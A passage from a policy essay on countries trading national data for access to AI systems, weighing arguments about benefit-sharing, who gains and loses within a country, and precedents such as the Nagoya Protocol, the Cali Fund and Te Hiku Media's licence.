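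The wider debate about sharing AI's benefits has the same division. In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the foreign-policy interests of leading states. Leading states can share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or some of the money AI generates. Trades of data for access usually involve the second of these, so they are easier to arrange than transfers of chips or know-how but less useful to a country that wants to build its own systems.

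They also list problems that apply to all three kinds of sharing. Leaders may refuse, and wider access may help criminals or intensify the race. A generous offer can become a means of pressure once the recipient depends on it. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country seeking self-determination would see this as a failure, while a leader seeking influence might see it as a success. A trailing state should therefore ask what a leader hopes to gain from a generous offer.

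Sharing may also be unnecessary. In a shorter version under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times and that the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. If this continues, a state may trade its data for access it could soon have bought cheaply. This argument is much stronger for a school tutor than for a restricted cyber model.

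Wiaterek and Snoeij doubt that sharing will change who holds power. They compare it to foreign aid, with Washington and Beijing choosing recipients to suit their rivalry. They also cite precedents from other fields. Poorer countries that allowed access to genetic resources usually did not get the resulting medical products in return, and most poorer countries gained no space industry despite the promise that space exploration would benefit all humankind.

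The critics' comparison with genetic resources is fair, but it omits the influenza contracts that Indonesia's protest helped bring about. AI exchanges so far are too recent or too small to show up in national incomes, so critics and optimists both argue mostly from analogy. The critics have the better case when a state sells a finished archive and receives only the use of a model, but the optimists do when new data keeps arriving and the state's own engineers take part in the training.

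### States with nothing scarce to offer

Many poor countries have no war footage, no national health database and no market that a developer would miss. If leaders reserve scarce computing capacity for countries that supply data, the others may get slower service or higher prices. A country that has useful records can also end up in this position if a neighbour sells nearly identical ones first.

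Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for health or farming. A village without electricity or a reliable internet connection gains nothing from the right to use the newest model. Clare and colleagues also mention lower prices in poorer regions, tools to defend against cyberattacks and pandemics, and a global fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. A fund lets recipients decide what they need, but it requires rich countries or companies to give up money, which they have shown little eagerness to do.

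Data owners could use their own contracts to help other countries. A coalition of health ministries could ask a developer to set aside a tenth of the reserved computing capacity for countries outside the coalition, much as some vaccine makers promise the WHO a tenth of their pandemic vaccine. The ministries would get a little less themselves, but some might accept that to win more governments' support for the coalition.

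### Who gains inside the trailing state

A government signs the deal, but the data often comes from people who take no part in the negotiations. Patients risk being identified from their records. They benefit if their hospitals get a better diagnostic system, but much less if the government trades the health ministry's data for a cyber model for the defence ministry. That trade might still be sensible for the country, since hackers attack hospitals too, but patients ought at least to know about it before they decide whether to opt out.

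Speakers of a small language gain from a better chatbot, but writers, translators and newspapers are worse off. Soldiers may get better drones from the footage they record, but a leak could show an enemy how their unit operates. The people they film, including civilians, face a risk without any benefit.

The terms affect companies that use AI differently from those that build it. A hospital software firm welcomes cheap access to a foreign model, but a local start-up that had hoped to train on the national archive may now face a foreign rival with the same data and a thousand times the computing power. Ukraine gave its own companies access to its training data before it admitted foreigners, which is a simple way to reduce this disadvantage. Dennis and colleagues raise a broader concern that the gains from AI will go to owners of capital rather than workers. If the owners live abroad, the trailing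 state cannot easily tax them to compensate people who lose their jobs.

A government's interests can differ from those of its citizens. Ministers get credit for a deal when they sign it, but a privacy scandal or a cancelled service may come after they have left office. Governments can also use a powerful model against their own citizens, and Clare and colleagues mention surveillance among the possible misuses of wider access. A deal that strengthens a state abroad may therefore also give it more power over its own people.

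Existing rules protect people's consent better than their share of the benefits. The EU's European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will let companies apply to use health records for purposes such as training algorithms, in most cases from 2029. Companies must work inside a secure computing system, and patients can opt out. Officials may charge for the cost of providing the data, but the regulation gives patients no share of developers' profits. It will probably make it hard for an EU government to reserve its records for one company in exchange for AI access.

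Rules for sharing benefits are more developed for plants, animals and microbes. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 lets countries require consent and agreed terms before foreigners use their genetic resources, though it does not cover human ones. Under the Cali Fund, launched in 2025, companies that profit from published genetic sequences should contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities. Payment is voluntary, but a government could use a similar formula to claim a share of the benefits from data that a company has already copied.

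Communities sometimes set their own terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings from volunteers to train speech software and allows others to use them only for the benefit of Māori. Its licence covers both consent and benefit, which national data laws rarely do, but it depends on the broadcaster having kept control of the recordings. Soldiers have much less say over how their data is used. The Third Geneva Convention, written in 1949, protects prisoners of war from public curiosity but does not address the use of a soldier's last moments as training data for someone else's drone.
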